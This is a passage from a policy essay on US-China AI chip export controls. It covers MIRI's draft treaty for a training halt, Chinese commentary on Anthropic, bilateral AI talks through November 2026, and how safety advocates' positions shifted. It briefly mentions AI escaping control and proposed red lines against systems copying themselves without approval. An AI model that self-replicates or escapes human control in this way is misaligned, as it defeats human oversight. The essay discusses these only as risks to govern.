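| **Exports** | Members restrict sales of AI chips and of the inputs for making them |

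The upper training limit is about three times the computation GPT-3 needed and a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 needed. Companies could keep running models they already had. The limit of 16 chips follows from the same numbers. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second but in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They could reach 10²² in 18 days, however, so a hidden group of chips within the size limit could carry out a training run that requires approval under the draft.

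The draft also restricts some research, because better algorithms would let people build more dangerous AI within these limits. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan gives up the American lead and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They add that a government that never worried about AI escaping control could still support a halt because it feared mass unemployment or terrorism. They are relying on the kind of agreement Sunstein described, but between Washington and Beijing.

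Both plans include export controls, but the present controls may make either plan harder to carry out. One difficulty is China's own chip industry. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, enough for 55,000 collections of 16, the largest size the draft leaves unmonitored. Inspectors would have to work inside Chinese factories, and the more the controls encourage China to make its own chips, the less a treaty can rely on records from Nvidia and TSMC.

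Smuggling creates another difficulty, because the owners of smuggled chips have good reason to hide them. A treaty that began with everyone declaring their chips would probably have to offer these owners amnesty.

On-chip mechanisms have also become suspect. In July 2025, after members of Congress proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained features that could locate it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that there was any back door. The tracking in the Chip Security Act might one day help verify a treaty, but a tracker that America designs to catch smugglers gives China a reason to distrust trackers in general. Both countries would need to be able to examine the design of any tracker used for a treaty. MIRI's draft avoids some of this problem by starting with human inspectors.

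### Qian and her critic

Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, addressed safety advocates in "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". According to the reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, she described American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese people or assumed that they supported it. Qian asked why anyone would "so naturally think" that a person from China would help. She quoted the saying that "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position. She therefore worried that calling the controls "AI safety" would make Chinese people distrust other safety work.

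Her critic accepted the anecdotes and called her advice to researchers "fantastic", but blamed the researchers for the trouble because they knew little about China despite knowing a great deal about chips. The critic thought that a policy can make the whole world safer and still create winners and losers, and that nobody should expect the losers to welcome it.

They disagree more seriously about whether the controls undermine other safety work. The reply illustrates the objection by saying that nobody takes health advice from someone who has just stabbed them in the chest. It answers that engagement has continued anyway, with some success on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say how they will handle dangerous models. It adds that Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe and do not need Western persuasion. It ranks controls with engagement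 first, controls alone second and engagement alone last, and compares the first option to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on reactor safety and waste.

The nuclear comparison supports Qian's argument about as much as her critic's. Nearly every country, including China, has joined the non-proliferation treaty, but the United States imposed the chip controls by itself. The ranking also depends on how dangerous the models are. The critic conceded that keeping China from building frontier models hampered engagement unnecessarily, because the models at the time seemed far from dangerous. That concession has been out of date since Anthropic released Mythos 5.

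In *Bridge or Border*, Qian argues more broadly that forcing scientists to choose between the United States and China leaves the world less able to withstand shared threats. Her critic could agree with that and still support the controls, provided that Chinese scientists can tell the people who restrict chips from the people who want to talk. That is harder when the same person does both, as in May 2024, when Tarun Chhabra, who had led the design of the controls at the White House, led the American delegation to the first official talks with China on AI.

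### How Chinese writers describe the controls

The two kinds of work are even harder to separate at Anthropic, which is both the American developer best known for warning about catastrophe and the one that campaigns hardest for chip controls. In a state newspaper for science and technology, Liang and Hu complained that Anthropic had used its May 2026 paper to urge Washington to slow China down instead of recommending dialogue, which they attributed to anxiety in their headline.

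Chinese commentators had reacted in much the same way when Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that several outlets called the company hypocritical for training its own models on other people's writing without permission. The technology site 36Kr thought Anthropic was invoking the threat from China to win a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Others noted Anthropic's statement that it could identify individual Chinese researchers from their use of its service, and took this as an argument for open models, whose use nobody can monitor. After reading another ChinaTalk article, on how Anthropic had become an enemy in China, one person wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that things looked "pretty brutal for the pause faction".

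Chinese scholars are less angry and more worried about the effect on cooperation. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026) in response to a House committee report called "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must". Xiao observed that beliefs like those in the report shape American policy whether or not anyone has fully proved them, and that Americans increasingly treat technological competition as a matter of national security.

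Another article from Tsinghua CISS finds contradictions on both sides. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls. The operators of a Chinese government database announced that they had found a back door in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. The article warns that this cycle could undermine the dialogue that both governments had just agreed to restart.

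These writers publish in a country that censors political debate, so they could hardly praise the controls even if they wanted to. But the differences between their accounts suggest that they are not only repeating a party line. The newspaper attacks an American company's motives, while the Tsinghua scholars criticise their own side's behaviour too and want the talks to succeed.

Some Chinese scientists also share the safety advocates' fears. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. Yi also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. However, he does not decide Chinese policy, and MIRI has a reason to collect encouraging quotations because the treaty it promotes needs a willing partner. The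 Carnegie Endowment (2025), which is not promoting a treaty, similarly found that China's new AI safety institute, CnAISDA, gives influence to experts who seem genuinely concerned about catastrophe. It also saw hints in a speech by Xi Jinping that these experts were being heard.

### What happened to the talks

China mostly kept taking part in talks after new restrictions, which is evidence against the claim that the controls destroyed the trust needed for them. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gaps in its first rule. Two weeks later a Chinese vice-minister attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and China signed a declaration with the United States and others that recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm.

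The two governments held their own talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. They announced no agreement and held no second round under Biden. The meeting is the critics' best evidence, since the controls plainly took up some of it.

But that November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China 16 days later. Beijing responded the next day by banning sales to the United States of several metals used in chips, but it did not withdraw from the nuclear agreement. Beijing sometimes breaks off talks in protest, as it did in July 2024 when it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, but it did not respond to the chip controls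 that way.

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other leading Western and Chinese researchers also continued to meet, in England in October 2023 and in Beijing in March 2024. At the Beijing meeting they proposed red lines for AI, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval. By then Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of frontier AI.

In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment listed obstacles to American cooperation with China's safety institute. These included doubts about the future of America's own institute, the Trump administration's greater interest in AI's opportunities than its dangers, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. Only the hawkish attitudes have much to do with the chip controls, and the controls are as much a result of those attitudes as a cause.

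Official talks resumed in 2026. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two sides discussed AI in September during a round of trade negotiations. When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the two sides could not agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical announcements from the two governments, except that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue".

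The channel is still mostly an intention. By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country might mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this exchange.

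The closest thing to an experiment in combining the controls with agreement came in November 2026, when the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on rented chips on the 16th and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military actions. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi's remark was closer to safety advocates' concerns than anything in Tim Scott's opening statement or Jim Banks's press release on the chip bills.

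Chip controls do not make talks impossible, but they might keep them shallow. The two governments have given up little in their agreements so far. Neither has accepted limits on training or foreign inspectors, and after Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Nobody knows whether China would have offered more if it could buy Nvidia's best chips. The lack of depth has a simpler explanation, at least on the American side. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

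### Who would lift the controls?

The controls can serve as leverage, as some supporters describe them, only if China believes that making concessions will end them. Suppose China values access to chips at *G* and values avoiding the limits it would have to accept at *L*, and it thinks there is a probability *q* that Washington would lift the controls and keep them lifted. The deal is attractive to China only if *qG* is greater than *L*. If *q* is a quarter, *G* has to be more than four times *L*.

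China has good reason to think *q* is low. In 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi objected to using the controls as a bargaining chip at all. David Feith wants a durable advantage in compute, which the United States would not have if it were ready to trade that advantage away. The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit what a president could offer. No leading hawk has said publicly what China could do about AI safety that would justify selling it the best chips.

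Trump has been the politician most willing to lift the controls, and he did so in exchange for rare earths and a share of Nvidia's revenue. Safety advocates opposed that deal because it did nothing for safety. Their objection was reasonable, but the letter that 20 of them and their allies signed did not say what China could have offered that would justify lifting the controls. A Chinese official reading it would have concluded that the signatories wanted the controls to stay.

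*G* may be falling as well. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best chip it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own industry. China would probably most value being able to buy advanced lithography machines, which would help it do that. Selling them would also be the riskiest concession for Washington to make on trust, because it would be hard to reverse. China could go on making chips with the machines after a deal collapsed, while a cut in chip sales hurts again as soon as the old chips become obsolete.

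Some supporters of the controls expect China to agree to a mutual halt because it fears losing. This would not require the United States to sell China any chips, so the argument is compatible with the hawks' refusal to lift the controls. But the United States would have to stop its own developers and give up its lead. In late 2025 MIRI estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Hawks who oppose selling H200 chips to China are unlikely to agree to a pause that lets it catch up.

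Chatham House doubts that chip controls are enough on their own. It recommends adding limits on training and checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud, because evading all of these at once is much harder than evading one. It also warns that gaps will open unless allies adopt the same system. A treaty would need many of the same measures, but Chatham House proposes them as a way for allies to restrict their adversaries. If the Chinese government first encounters inspections in that form, it might be slow to accept them in a treaty.

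The alliance has not yet faced a proposal to exchange the controls for a verified agreement. In Shenzhen the two governments kept the chip controls separate from their talks on AI. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and, in the same interview, that China's remote access to chips had been curtailed. This separation allowed hawks to keep their restrictions while safety advocates got talks. Another summit is due in Miami in mid-December, but the issues left over from Shenzhen mainly concern tariffs. A ceiling on AI that applied equally to both countries would end this arrangement, because it would require hawks to accept parity with China.

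### Did the alliance change safety advocates' minds?

Working with hawks could have led safety advocates to want an American lead for its own sake, or to give up on agreement with China. Some advocates clearly say different things now than they did before 2022, but much else has changed since then, so the alliance may not be the reason.

| | Earlier view | Later view | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
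| **Dario Amodei** | 2017: a race with China would invite a safety disaster | 2024 onwards: democracies should lead and deny China chips | Expected powerful AI within a few years; ran a company with Chinese competitors |
| **Jason Matheny** | 2019: no general controls on AI chips | 2024: co-wrote a call for a democratic advantage in the most advanced AI | Scaling laws; had served in the White House |
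| **Saif Khan** | 2020: sell China chips for peaceful uses | 2021 to 2022: helped design a ban on selling the best ones | Scaling laws; joined the National Security Council |
| **Max Tegmark** | 2017: his institute's principles asked developers to cooperate on safety | 2024: called the race to AGI a suicide race | Expected AGI sooner |
| **Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh** | 2018: talk of a race is itself dangerous | 2026: Americans largely invented China's race to superintelligence | Chinese models had come close to American ones |
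| **MIRI** | Until the early 2020s: mostly technical research on controlling AI | 2025: drafted a halt led by the United States and China | Lost hope of solving the technical problem in time |

Shorter timelines and Chinese progress cannot by themselves explain the positions in the table. Tegmark, Ó hÉigeartaigh and MIRI followed the same news as Amodei, but none of them began to argue for an American lead. Expecting superintelligence soon made Tegmark and MIRI more anxious for both countries to stop. A short timeline makes the choice of policy towards China more urgent, but which policy a person supports still depends on how hard they think AI is to control and how much they fear Chinese power.

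Amodei, Matheny and Khan had all worked in government or run a company that dealt with it, which fits Oliver Habryka's suspicion that Washington turns safety advocates into hawks. But people's views also influence where they choose to work. Matheny was already worried in 2019 that democracies would lose their lead, and someone without that worry might not have wanted a job at the National Security Council.

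The order of events is also evidence against the idea that China hawks simply converted AI safety advocates. Khan changed his position on chips before there was much of an alliance, and the policy he helped write did much to create one. Amodei proposed the entente strategy three months before he co-wrote a Wall Street Journal article with Matt Pottinger, so their partnership grew out of views he already held. Earlier contacts with officials may have influenced him, but there is no good public evidence of what was said.

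Anthropic's commercial interest is a stronger rival explanation. The controls hurt its Chinese competitors, and a chief executive can easily come to believe what is good for the company. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, treats the company's position as an article of faith. But self-interest does not explain why Amodei also asked for a law that could block his own company's products. He had also kept his safety reason for the controls when he added the hawks' reasons.

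Scott Alexander did the same in his essay on safety laws. He runs no AI company and holds no government post, so he is better evidence than Amodei that the hawks' thinking had spread within the movement. But he was arguing with people who accused safety advocates of helping China, which gave him a reason to stress what he shared with them.

The change of government similarly affected what people said in public. Under Biden, an official could restrict chips in October 2023 and discuss catastrophic risk at Bletchley in November. In 2025 the new administration had little interest in hearing about catastrophe, so advocates who wanted its attention spoke about military power and American competitiveness. Brad Carson's letters and statements from that year could be explained by this pressure, so they are weak evidence of what he believed.

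The alliance probably changed safety advocates' public arguments more than their beliefs, and it affected those who lobbied Congress much more than those who did not. Belfield and MIRI both say what China would have to do to get access to chips or to end the race. Few of the advocates who lobbied for the chip bills have been as specific. Because of their public arguments, these advocates will have to explain to their allies in Congress why they are willing to consider a serious agreement if Beijing ever offers one.
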